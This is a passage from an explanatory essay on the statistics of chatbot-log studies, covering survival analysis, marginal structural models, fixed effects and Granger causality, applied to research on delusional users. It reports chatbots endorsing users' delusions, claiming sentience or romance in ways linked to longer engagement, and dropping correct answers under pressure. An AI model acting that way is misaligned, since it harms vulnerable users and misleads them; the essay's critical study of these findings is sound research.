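Participants could also choose which conversations to share, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the logs often don't cover a user's whole history. Five participants shared only one conversation each. These conversations ran from 125 to 1,302 messages, far above the collection's median of 14, and it seems likely that the participants chose the one in which things went wrong. This can't affect the length estimate much, because the five conversations contain less than 1% of the messages. It matters more for averages across participants, where these five people make up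 over a quarter of the weight.

The team's later work, *DelusionEval*, gives some idea of how strong selection can be. The researchers picked passages from these logs because they showed harmful behaviour, then had GPT-4o write new replies to the same histories. Labels for delusion appeared in 50.3% of the new replies and 86.2% of the originals, most of which GPT-4o had also written. The researchers expected a drop because they had chosen the passages for their bad replies. Some of the drop may be due to missing context, since *DelusionEval* couldn't reproduce the original conversations' hidden instructions and saved memories.

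### From "could" to "promoted"

In their abstract, Moore and colleagues write that romance and claims of sentience "could promote or result from" over-engagement, which is about as much as the logs support. In their conclusion, they omit the second possibility and write, "Relational themes promoted extremely long conversations." They cite the section with the regression as evidence.

The researchers also describe users' belief that the chatbot was sentient as playing a key role in how much they used it, but they base this on their own reading of the transcripts. Such evidence is worth taking seriously, because reading a whole conversation can show a user returning repeatedly to a love letter, a pattern that a coefficient wouldn't reveal. It still doesn't show what that user would have done without the letter.

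Elsewhere in the paper they state that their work shows correlations, and they call for research on causal links, especially studies that follow people over time. Their companion paper, *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tries to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. The study has since appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability, and the team's online summary uses only "correlate" and "predict" for the relationships it reports. "Predict" is a little too strong for the length result, because the formula uses the conversation's total length to calculate how much is left.

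Press accounts of the study were less careful. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a news article from the university's AI institute, describes the data as 19 conversations, but the data contained thousands of conversations from 19 people. It also states as fact that chatbots amplify distorted beliefs and so lead some people to dangerous acts. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, for the news site Futurism, Harrison Dupré wrote that claims of sentience and intimacy "were found to double user engagement". But Jared Moore, the study's first author, said in the same article that in his team's cohort, the conversations after such messages "tended to be about twice as long".

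## What does survival analysis add?

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a death, a machine breaking down or a user leaving. Its main advantage for chat logs is that it never needs a conversation's total length. The analyst counts, turn by turn, how many conversations are still going and how many of those end. This removes immortal time bias but not confounding, and it raises new questions about why conversations end and who remains in the later turns.

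### The hazard at each turn

If T is the turn at which a conversation ends, the hazard of ending at turn t can be written as

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a conversation goes on past turn t. To get past turn 3 it must first get past turns 1 and 2, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 10% at every turn, 73% of conversations go on past turn 3.

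To estimate how a behaviour changes the hazard, an analyst can fit a logistic regression:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β × behaviour(t) + γ × history(t)

Here α(t) is a baseline for each turn, behaviour(t) is 1 if the reply at turn t shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and history(t) stands for anything else worth adjusting for, such as the topic so far. e^β is the odds of the conversation ending after the behaviour divided by the odds without it. The data have one row for each turn of each conversation, so a 12-turn conversation has 11 rows marked "continued" and one marked "ended".

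Because the values can change from row to row, a conversation whose first affectionate reply comes at turn 12 counts as having had no affection for its first eleven turns. At turn 12, the regression compares it only with other conversations that reached turn 12. Neither group had to last longer than the other to qualify, so the comparison doesn't credit affection with immortal time. For the imaginary chatbot whose affection had no effect, it correctly gives a hazard of 10% after both kinds of reply.

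Yang and colleagues describe a related method that treats the data as a series of small trials. At each turn, the analyst takes the conversations with no affection so far, splits them by whether the next reply is affectionate, and follows both groups from that point. If a conversation in the neutral group later gets an affectionate reply, the analyst stops following it in that trial.

Suppose 1,000 conversations reach turn 10. In 100 of them the tenth reply is affectionate, and 8 of these end there. In the other 900 the reply is neutral, and 90 end there. The hazard at turn 10 is therefore 8% for the affectionate group and 10% for the neutral group. If these hazards stayed constant, the affectionate group would last another 12.5 turns on average (1/0.08) and the neutral group another 10 (1/0.10), counting the tenth.

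But a hazard that stayed at 8% would mean that the effect of one reply never wore off, or that the later replies were affectionate too. If the hazard went back to 10% at turn 11, the averages would be 10.2 and 10 turns. The same result at turn 10 could therefore mean two and a half extra turns or a fifth of a turn, and the analyst can only tell which from the turns that follow. The result could also be chance, because with 8 endings out of 100, the true hazard could easily be anywhere between about 4% and 15%. The regression addresses this by pooling many turns, but it assumes that β is the same at all of them unless the analyst lets it vary.

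### Choosing the event

Survival analysis can also time events other than the end of a conversation. *Spot The Bot*, an evaluation method from 2020, measured how many exchanges passed before human judges recognised a chatbot as a machine, partly to test a hunch that bots are easier to recognise in longer conversations.

When survival analysis is applied to harmful behaviour, the choice of event determines which direction of cause is being studied. If the event is the user leaving, the behaviour is a predictor, and β describes how it relates to continuation. If the event is the first harmful reply, the predictors are features of the conversation up to that point, and the hazard describes how the risk of the behaviour changes as the conversation goes on. Both analyses can use the same log and produce similar-looking curves, so it's easy to cite one as evidence for the other.

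A survival curve also doesn't show whether a long conversation is a good one. *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, let simulated users quit at any point in a dialogue of up to 15 turns and treated an early exit as a failure by the model. Users also stayed longer with models that scored better overall. Someone worried about dependence on chatbots might rank the same models in the opposite order.

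### Timing a model's failures

Two studies have used hazard models to study when a language model fails. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) gave nine language models academic questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. They then sent up to eight scripted messages meant to make the model change its answer, including misleading hints, emotional appeals and rudeness. The event was the first wrong answer, and the data included 36,951 turns.

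The hazard rose sharply when a user message differed a lot in meaning from the one before. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio (the factor by which the hazard is multiplied) was about 4.7. Since the messages came from fixed templates, a big change in meaning may partly reflect a switch to a more effective kind of pressure.

Li and colleagues also report that the running total of these changes protected models from failure, which they take as a sign that models adapt. This is much less convincing, because a running total can only grow as a conversation goes on. To check the result, they used a model with one summary of the changes per conversation. A conversation that failed at turn 2 had only one change to add up, while one that lasted to turn 8 had seven. Surviving longer therefore produces a higher total, which is another case of immortal time bias.

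The paper's turn-by-turn regression avoids that problem, but conversations that got through several big changes may have done so because their questions were easy. The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the highest totals as failing sooner than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

The study's warning system doesn't depend on separating cause from consequence, because a signal can predict failure without causing it. In a test on 140 conversations, the system raised an alert before the wrong answer in 76% of those that failed and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't.

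*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a model chose whether to wait or to take the smaller reward and end the run. Across 84,540 runs of eight models, about 17% ended early, and roughly 6% ended at the first step. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, some failed mostly at the start, and two had hazard peaks both early and late.

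Compared with telling a model to act as an adult, telling it to act as a child multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 8.65, and telling it to act as an old person multiplied them by 5.6. Letting a model see what others were doing made almost no difference.

In both studies, the researchers set the maximum length at eight messages or 20 steps, and no user could leave early. This makes the hazard of failure easier to interpret, because departures can't distort it, but it also means the results don't show whether a model's behaviour keeps people talking.

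A script can also make the content of the messages change with the turn number. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026), the simulated user became more abusive over five turns. None of the 384 replies at each of the first three turns ended the conversation, but 4 did at turn 4 and 62 did at turn 5. The paper notes that this design can't separate the effect of the accumulated abuse from the effect of the harsher final message.

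### When a log stops before the user does

In real logs, users choose when to leave, but the logs don't always record that choice. Statisticians call it censoring when observation stops before the event happens. A conversation may hit the model's context limit, which is the most text it can take in at once, or the user may download her data halfway through. The standard treatment counts such a conversation at every turn until observation stops, then drops it without recording an ending.

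In one of the datasets in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), sessions were limited to 15 minutes. An analyst who counted every stop at 15 minutes as a departure would mistake the time limit for a sudden loss of interest. Treating those stops as censored is better, but it assumes that these users would otherwise have left at the same rate as similar users who were still talking. That assumption is doubtful when conversations end because they reach a context limit, since that limit cuts off the longest conversations and those with the longest messages.

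A new chat window causes the opposite problem, because a user who opens one to continue the same discussion appears to have left. Users differ in how readily they open new windows. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) found shared conversations of more than 700 turns and suggests that their users hadn't opened a new chat when they changed the subject. If affectionate replies make people want to stay in the same window as "their" companion, the hazard of ending would fall after those replies even if nobody spent more time talking.

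Hazard models of when people stop using chatbots show how much these choices matter. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 students and modelled the number of weeks until each student stopped using ChatGPT. Wrong or inconsistent answers had a hazard ratio of 0.01, as if they cut the risk of stopping by 99%. The team takes this as a sign that students were resilient and worked through ChatGPT's errors rather than giving up.

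There are more mundane explanations. Every history ends when the student donated it, so a student who kept using ChatGPT the next day still counts as having stopped. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against reading the ratios as forecasts. The model also has 23 predictors but only 36 endings, far too few to estimate such ratios reliably.

It also seems to have one row per student, with each behaviour recorded as a single figure for the student's whole history. If those figures are counts, students who stayed longer had more time to accumulate wrong answers and every other behaviour. That would explain why job applications, code writing and multiple-choice questions all have ratios of 0.01 or 0.02 as well. In the same study's week-by-week regression, which uses only the previous week's behaviour, wrong answers predict *less* use the following week.

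*Nonusage Attrition of Adolescents in an mHealth Promotion Intervention*, a study of a health app that included a chatbot, used a safer design. It related the time each teenager spent on each part of the app in the first week to when they dropped out over the next 12 weeks, so later use couldn't affect the usage measure. More time in the self-regulation section predicted a lower risk of dropping out (hazard ratio 0.90), while time with the chatbot didn't add significantly to the prediction. But keen teenagers presumably used the app more in the first week and also stayed longer, so the lower risk may not be an effect of the app.

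### Different reasons for leaving

A single hazard combines users who leave for different reasons. Suppose 4% of users leave satisfied and 6% leave annoyed after neutral replies, while 7% leave satisfied and 3% leave annoyed after affectionate replies. The hazard is 10% in both cases, so the analyst would find no effect, even though affection changed why users left.

The remedy is to estimate a separate hazard for each kind of ending, but logs rarely record why a conversation ended. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found a goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and goodbyes were more common in longer conversations. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of a chatbot for planning the day, 109 of 336 conversations ended with the user leaving a message unanswered.

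Guessing the reason from the text is hard as well. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways users disengage into eight types. They then had language models read 735 real eight-turn conversations and predict, turn by turn, when the user would leave. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted the exact turn 10.7% of the time. Picking one of the eight turns at random would have been right 12.5% of the time, though the models didn't know that every conversation had eight turns. Either the models are poor at interpreting users or much of what makes people leave isn't in the conversation.

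Services staffed by people collect better information about why clients leave. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) separates crisis-counselling conversations that reached a proper close from those the client abandoned, using signs such as a last message in which the counsellor says they haven't heard from the client. Clients of a text-therapy service described in *Taking a turn for the better* (2024) can choose a reason when they cancel, such as "I met my goal / I feel better", the cost, or unhelpful treatment. A chatbot company could also ask its users why they are cancelling.

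Competing endings also matter when the event is the first harmful reply, because a user who leaves can no longer receive one. With the imaginary chatbot whose affection has no effect, about 33% of conversations contain an affectionate reply by turn 20. A survival curve that treats departures as censoring gives 64%, the share expected if every user stayed for 20 turns. The first figure measures how many conversations are affected and the second measures the chatbot's tendency to give such replies, so confusing them introduces an error of about a factor of two.

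### Who is left after ten turns

A changing mix of people can distort the hazard, just as it made a behaviour look more common at later turns in the earlier example of lonely users. If half of all users are patient and leave at a rate of 5% per turn, and the other half are restless and leave at 20%, the average hazard at the first turn is 12.5%. After ten turns, 60% of the patient users remain but only 11% of the restless ones, so patient users make up 85% of those left and the average hazard has fallen to 7.3%. Nobody's tendency to leave has changed, even though the falling average makes it look as if people become more attached the longer they talk.

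If patient users also elicit the harmful behaviour in 6% of turns and restless users in 1%, its overall rate rises from 3.5% to 5.2% over the same ten turns. An analyst who plotted both rates would see the behaviour become more common as people became less likely to leave, and might well conclude that one caused the other.

Comparing users at the same turn doesn't solve this. At the first turn, 7.1% of users who receive the behaviour leave, compared with 12.7% of everyone else, because most of those who receive it are patient. The behaviour has no effect in this example. The gap comes from ordinary confounding, not immortal time, and the remedy is to adjust for each user's patience, if the analyst can measure it.

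After ten turns, the same comparison gives 5.4% and 7.4%. The apparent effect has shrunk because few restless users remain in either group. A hazard ratio that moves toward 1 over a conversation is therefore weak evidence that users get used to the behaviour.

The same doubt applies to the shapes of Bogdanov and colleagues' survival curves. The curves combine models acting as children, which gave in easily, with models acting as adults. Those acting as children would give in and leave the sample first, so the combined hazard would fall even if the hazard for each character stayed flat. The regression includes the assigned character, which removes this problem from the comparisons between conditions but not from the shape of the combined curves.

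A real effect can create a similar distortion. If affection makes restless users stay longer, then the users still present at turn 20 who received it will include a larger share of restless people than those who didn't. They may leave faster after that, and affection would seem to have stopped working or even to drive people away.

### A mood that earlier replies have changed

A user's mood affects both whether she leaves and what she writes, and what she writes affects how the chatbot replies. Mood is therefore a confounder, and the usual advice is to adjust for it. But her mood at turn 10 depends partly on the replies at turns 1 to 9, so it is also a mediator of those replies' effect on whether she leaves, and mediators are usually not adjusted for.

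*Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same problem with antidepressants. The severity of a woman's depression affects whether she takes the drug, and taking it early in pregnancy affects how depressed she is later. In a chat, this two-way influence can occur at every turn. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, scores messages for sycophancy and fits regressions in both directions, from the model's last reply to the user's next message and from the user's message to the model's reply.

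*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) uses an invented example that shows how badly this can go wrong. The example is abstract, but its numbers can be applied to a chatbot. In the chatbot version, each of 15,000 users receives two replies, each either affectionate or neutral. The first is chosen at random. Some users are irritated after it, and their irritation affects which kind of reply they get second. The outcome is whether the user leaves soon afterwards.

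| First reply | Mood after it | Users | Get an affectionate second reply | Leave after affectionate second reply | Leave after neutral second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate | Irritated | 900 | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Affectionate | Calm | 3,600 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Neutral | Irritated | 6,300 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Neutral | Calm | 4,200 | 20% | 35% | 30% |

Because the example is invented, we know what would have happened under every combination of replies. If everyone had received two neutral replies, 66% would have left, compared with 48% if everyone had received two affectionate replies. Affection lowers departures by 18 percentage points, mostly because an affectionate first reply cuts the share of irritated users from 60% to 20%.

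Of the users who received two affectionate replies, 51% left, compared with 39% of those who received two neutral ones. This simple comparison makes affection seem to *raise* departures by 12 percentage points, because the chatbot gave most of its second-round affection to irritated users, who were likely to leave anyway.

The ordinary way to adjust for irritation is to compare irritated users with irritated users and calm ones with calm ones, then average the results. This gives 59% for both groups. Affection seems to do nothing because the adjustment removes the main way it works in this example, which is by keeping people calm. In real data, the adjustment can also add another bias. Someone who is irritated despite a kind first reply may be having a bad day, so the irritated users in the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

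*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) offers an alternative to comparing people in the same mood. A marginal structural model is an equation for the outcome that would follow from each possible sequence of replies if everyone received it. To estimate it, the analyst weights each user by 1 divided by the probability of the replies she received, given her history up to each reply.

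Among the users in the table who received two neutral replies, each irritated user counts ten times, because only 10% of irritated users got a neutral second reply. The 630 who did therefore represent all 6,300. Each calm user counts 1.25 times, because 80% of calm users got a neutral second reply, so 3,360 people represent 4,200. Of the irritated users, 90% leave, compared with 30% of the calm ones, so the weighted average is 66%, which is the true figure. The same calculation for two affectionate replies gives 48%, which is also correct.

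In the reweighted data, irritation no longer predicts who receives affection, so it can't confound the comparison. The analyst hasn't held irritation fixed, so the estimate still includes any effect of affection that passes through it.

For a hazard model, the analyst multiplies the weights from turn to turn, then fits the logistic regression to the weighted rows with mood left out. *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) used this method on 143,194 person-months of data from 2,178 HIV-positive men. Men with fewer of the immune cells that HIV destroys were more likely to start the drug and more likely to die, and the drug also affected the number of cells.

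The death rate among men taking the drug was 3.6 times that of the others. Adjusting for their health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. With the weights, it was 0.7, so the drug now appeared to save lives. A second set of weights adjusted for censoring by giving more weight to remaining men who resembled the dropouts. An analyst could handle conversations that hit a context limit the same way.

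### What the weights assume

The weights correct only for what the analyst has measured. Robins and colleagues call the absence of unmeasured confounders an untestable assumption, and in medicine it is hard to meet, since a doctor may react to something that never reaches the patient's file. The assumption would be easier to defend for a text chatbot whose log contained the model's whole input, and an analyst might get the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them. But most logs lack the hidden instructions and stored notes, which may be what makes one user's chatbot affectionate and another's not.

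The method also requires the label to mean roughly the same thing each time. If the analyst estimates the probabilities with a regression, that regression must be approximately correct too. Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that this regression is separate from the outcome model and can have its own errors.

Finally, both kinds of reply must be possible after every kind of history. A chatbot playing a lover may be affectionate in almost every reply, and one answering tax questions in almost none, so the log contains no comparable users who received the other kind. Replies that are possible but rare are also a problem, because they produce large weights. A user who received two affectionate replies, each with a 5% probability, counts as at least 400 people. Robins and colleagues reduce such weights by using a different numerator, the probability of the same replies given only the earlier replies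 and not the user's changing state. If affection is equally rare for everyone, this brings the weight back to about 1, but if it was rare only for people in this user's situation, her weight stays large. After fifty turns, a handful of users like her can determine the whole result.

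## Does comparing a conversation with itself help?

Comparing each user, or each conversation, with itself can remove some unmeasured confounders, which the weights of a marginal structural model can't do. If a woman is equally lonely at every turn, her loneliness can't explain a difference between the turns where the chatbot is affectionate and those where it is neutral. The comparison doesn't remove confounders that change from turn to turn, such as her mood or the topic.

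### Subtracting what stays the same

The regression version of this idea uses fixed effects, which are separate baselines for each user:

y(i,t) = a(i) + β × x(i,t) + u(i,t)

Here y is the outcome for user i at turn t, and x is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The fixed effect a(i) contains everything about the user that doesn't change, and u contains everything else. Subtracting each user's own averages removes a(i):

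y(i,t) − average y(i) = β × [x(i,t) − average x(i)] + [u(i,t) − average u(i)]

If a user's chatbot is affectionate in every reply, or in none, x always equals its average, so that user adds nothing to the estimate of β.

The analyst can also compare each conversation with its own baseline. This helps control for the hidden instructions, personas and saved notes that most logs omit, because they usually stay the same throughout a conversation.

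The choice of baseline can matter a lot. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), language models played both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations. When a simulated user treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thought, the assistant was 17.1 percentage points more likely to present itself as having one in its reply. Giving each conversation its own baseline reduced this figure to 10.9 points. It also reduced the assistant's apparent influence on the user's next message by more than two thirds, from 7.0 points to 2.1.

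Fixed effects can also make an association stronger. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied slow replies in WildChat. When a reply took about 2.7 times as long as similar replies, users were 1.3 percentage points less likely to send another message. Among replies to the same internet address, the difference was 2.4 points. However, the 4.4 million replies went to 1.8 million addresses, and addresses with only one reply can't contribute to this comparison. The second figure therefore describes heavier users, who may be less patient.

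Even when we compare a user only with herself, a mood that comes and goes can produce a false gap. In the earlier example of 100 conversations at turn 12, differences in loneliness produced a false gap of 24 points. If all 100 conversations were with one user who was lonely on half of the nights, the arithmetic would be the same, and so would the false gap.

### When the outcome happens only once

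A conversation ends only once, always at its last turn, which makes it awkward to study the ending by comparing turns of the same conversation. The case-crossover design, which Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991, was made for outcomes like this. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* (Shahn, Hernán and Robins, 2022) illustrates it with a study of exercise and heart attacks. In a simplified version, researchers ask each patient whether they exercised in the hour before the heart attack and whether they did in the same hour the day before. Patients who exercised at both times or neither are left out. The estimate is the number who exercised only just before the heart attack divided by the number who exercised only the day before. The original study's estimate was 5.9.

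For a chatbot, the analyst can compare the last reply of each conversation with the reply before it. Users of the imaginary chatbot have a 5% chance of leaving after an affectionate reply and a 10% chance after a neutral one. In 10,000 conversations with at least two turns, about 243 have an affectionate last reply after a neutral one, and about 513 have a neutral last reply after an affectionate one. The ratio is 0.47, which equals the odds of leaving after an affectionate reply divided by the odds of leaving after a neutral one. The regression on the number of messages remaining showed no effect for this chatbot.

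But the method assumes that if affection has no effect, it is equally likely at both turns. Suppose that affection doesn't influence whether people leave, but the chatbot becomes more affectionate as conversations go on, from 10% of replies at one turn to 12% at the next. The same calculation gives (0.12 × 0.90) / (0.88 × 0.10) = 1.23. The analyst would wrongly conclude that affection drives people away, when the result comes only from affection being more common at later turns.

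*Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a review of designs in which people act as their own controls, describes a correction called the case-time-control design, which measures the trend in a comparison group and divides it out. With chat logs, the comparison group could be conversations that continue past the same turn. These would also show a ratio of 1.23, and dividing 1.23 by 1.23 gives 1, the right answer. The correction assumes that the trend is the same in both groups.

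Goodbyes could easily break that assumption. A user who has already decided to leave may type "good night, I'm off to bed", get a warm reply, and go. Conversations that continue contain fewer such messages, so their trend wouldn't correct for the warm farewells. An analyst could drop conversations with an explicit goodbye, but many people stop wanting to talk a few turns before they say so, if they say so at all.

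Shahn and colleagues trust the case-crossover design more for testing whether there is any effect than for measuring its size. In one of their examples, a treatment doubles the risk for half the population and multiplies it by ten for the other half. A randomised trial would give an overall risk ratio of 4.67, while the case-crossover design gives 5.5. The design gives too much weight to the group whose chance of treatment is closer to 50%, because the treatment of people in that group more often differs between the two times being compared.

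An analyst can instead compare different conversations of the same user. The hazard model then gives each user a separate baseline and tests whether their conversations are less likely to end after an affectionate reply than after a neutral one at the same turn. This controls for how talkative each user generally is, but not for differences between one user's conversations, such as a long romantic screenplay and a short question about tax.

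### Outcomes that repeat

Message length, the delay before the user's next message and whether she confides something personal can all be measured many times in one conversation. Chen and colleagues found that users who continued after the same 2.7-fold slowdown in replies took about 19% longer to send their next request. But these outcomes can be measured only for users who stay. If affection makes reluctant users send one more short message instead of leaving, average message length will fall even if nobody writes less than before.

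The self-controlled case series was originally a method for studying vaccine side effects. It compares how often an event happens to a person in a period after an exposure with how often it happens to the same person at other times. One study that Bots and colleagues describe looked for a rare nerve disorder between 4 and 42 days after a Covid vaccination. The event must be repeatable or rare. It also must not cut observation short, so researchers can't use the method when the event is the end of a conversation. They could use it to study whether users confide more in the five turns after an affectionate reply than in their other turns.

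The comparison also requires that the event doesn't affect the exposure. This is doubtful for chatbots, since confiding in one tends to prompt an affectionate reply. To check for this kind of problem, *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* plotted hospital admissions by the number of days before or after vaccination. There were fewer admissions than usual in the 28 days before vaccination, apparently because people who had just been in hospital were less likely to get vaccinated, so the study treated those days separately. A similar plot for a chat log would probably show a rise in confiding just before the affectionate reply.

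### Before and after the first harmful reply

An event study turns that plot into an estimate. The analyst labels the first harmful reply in each conversation as turn 0, then plots the user's average message length from turn −5 to turn +5. Giving each conversation its own baseline removes stable differences between conversations, and conversations that have reached the same turn without a harmful reply show what would normally happen at that point. If messages get longer only after turn 0, the reply may be the cause. If they were already getting longer before it, which economists call a pre-trend, something else probably caused the increase.

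A flat line before turn 0 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a user's messages average 40 words and vary at random, and the chatbot tends to become affectionate after two long messages in a row. The two messages before the first affectionate reply might then average 60 words each. Because these averages are equal, a check that uses only those two messages shows no trend. The next message averages 40 words again, and the analyst wrongly concludes that affection shortened messages by a third.

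Bonhomme (2025) explains in *Back to Feedback* that the check tests whether the outcome was changing before the event, but the bias depends on how unusual its level was just before the event. A plot that went further back would show the jump from 40 words to 60, if the conversation had been going for long enough. Bonhomme also cites a reanalysis of a job-training programme in which the data passed the check, yet the estimates were far from those of a randomised experiment. Finding a pre-trend is much more informative than finding none.

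Comparing a conversation with itself is also harder when effects last. If a love letter at turn 5 makes a user write longer messages for the rest of the evening, the later turns don't show how she writes without affection. Comparing turn 6 with turn 8 would show no effect, because the letter affected both. Epidemiologists leave a gap, known as a wash-out period, between the times they compare. One study in the review by Bots and colleagues compared antibiotic use in the 60 days before an aortic aneurysm or tear with use 90 to 150 days before, which leaves a 30-day gap. A wider gap in a chat gives the effect more time to fade, but the topic and the user's mood are also more likely to change. The love letter also stays in the prefix, where the chatbot can refer to it at any time.

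These designs therefore work well for studying brief effects of brief exposures, but poorly for studying dependence that builds up over months, which is the harm many people worry about most.

### A bias in short conversations

Fixed effects and event studies also require that past outcomes don't affect later exposure. Bonhomme argues that this is often unrealistic in economics. In a chat it is almost always false, because the reply responds to what the user just wrote.

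The resulting bias is worst when each conversation is short. Suppose a conversation has five messages of unrelated lengths. If one message is longer than the average of all five, the mean length of the other four must be below that average. Once the analyst subtracts the average, a long message therefore seems to make the next one shorter. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) explains that, in general, subtracting the average mixes the random error at each turn with the errors at all the others.

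Economists call this Nickell bias. If ρ is the true effect of one message's length on the next, and the conversation has T pairs of successive messages, then under standard assumptions the bias is approximately

−(1 + ρ) / T

With ten pairs, a true effect of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.35. Half the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected have 14 messages or fewer, so they contain at most about seven user messages and six pairs. With six pairs, a true effect of zero would be estimated at about −0.17. Adding more conversations wouldn't reduce the bias, because it depends on the length of each conversation.

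Leaving the user's previous message out of the regression doesn't remove the bias. *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows that a bias of the same order remains if the predictor responds to past outcomes, as a chatbot's affection does. Corrections exist, but they require further assumptions. Yan and colleagues, who studied conversations of at most ten exchanges, cite Nickell's work when they call their estimates descriptive rather than causal.

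### What Granger causality means

With two series that affect each other, such as a user's messages and a chatbot's replies, researchers often ask which one helps to predict the other. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves the prediction of the other series beyond what that other series' own past can do. The name comes from the economist Clive Granger, who formalised the idea in 1969. As a formula, x Granger-causes y if

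variance of error (using the past of y and x) < variance of error (using the past of y only)

Because delusional users tend to stay delusional, a chatbot's delusional reply counts only if it helps predict what the user says next, beyond what the user's earlier messages already predict.

The term "Granger causality" is misleading, because one variable can help predict another without causing it. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. In his simplified version, neither measurement affects the other. A researcher who recorded only heart rate and blood pressure could still find that one Granger-causes the other, because each contains information about breathing.

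### Four paths for a delusion

*The Dynamics of Delusion* applies this idea to the logs of the 19 people in the Stanford study. It uses labels for whether each message endorses a delusion. By those labels, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' did.

The model has four pathways: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to her later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Each pathway has a hidden level of influence, z, that rises with each delusional message and then decays. For a user's message at turn t,

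log-odds of delusion = α + β₁ × z₁(t) + β₂ × z₂(t)

where z₁ is the influence of the chatbot's messages and z₂ that of the user's own. Each z follows

z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t − 1) + new delusional messages]

so a larger λ means that influence fades faster. Every z starts at zero in a new conversation. The intercept α and the coefficients differ from person to person, which accounts for stable differences in how prone each participant was to delusional messages.

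The team then removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and refitted the model. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much worse the smaller model fits, was 2988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom. By chance alone, it would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. So the chatbot's messages clearly help predict the user's next ones.

| Pathway | Average β | Half-life in turns | Odds of delusion just after one delusional message | Average contribution to the log-odds |
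|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 times | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 times | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 times | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 times | 1.09 |

The fourth column is calculated from the published β and λ for a typical participant. A user's delusional message is strongly associated with the chatbot's next reply, but this association fades so quickly that by the third reply it is weaker than the chatbot's association with the user. The largest pathway overall runs from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. It raised the odds of a delusional message at least 7.4-fold in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while the pathway from users' earlier messages to their later ones did so in under 3% of user messages.

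The team compares the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. If that is right, safety tests should check whether a model can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

### A topic can produce the same result

The likelihood-ratio test shows that the chatbot's messages carry extra information about what the user will write next. It doesn't show why, and a topic that lasts for several turns would be enough to produce this result.

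Suppose that users and chatbots have no influence on each other, and that 30% of turns are about a theory of faster-than-light travel. In those turns, 50% of the user's messages and 80% of the chatbot's endorse a delusion. On other topics, 2% of the user's messages and 5% of the chatbot's do. The overall rates are then about 16% for users and 28% for chatbots, close to those in the real logs.

Suppose a user's last message was not delusional and the topic stays the same for her next message. The chance that her next message is delusional is 39% if the chatbot's reply was delusional and 4% if it was not. The reply predicts her next message very well, but only because it shows which topic they are discussing.

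The real model uses the user's whole history within the conversation, which also contains information about the topic, so the gap would be smaller. But as long as topics change, the chatbot's latest reply is more recent evidence of the topic than the user's earlier messages, so it would still improve the prediction. The separate intercept for each person doesn't fix this, because one person can discuss physics delusions in the morning and recipes at night. The model has no term for the topic, the user's mood or the individual conversation.

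Errors in the labels make this worse. If the user's labels are a noisy record of what the user believes, the chatbot's labels can act as a second measurement of that belief and improve the prediction even if the chatbot has no effect on the belief. The labelling model also saw the preceding messages, so its errors may depend on them.

The same alternative explanation applies to the chatbot's influence on itself. Hidden instructions, saved notes or a persistent topic could make its delusional messages cluster even if no message affected the next. It is plausible that the chatbot's earlier words influence its later ones, because they stay in its prefix, but this model can't separate that influence from the other explanations.

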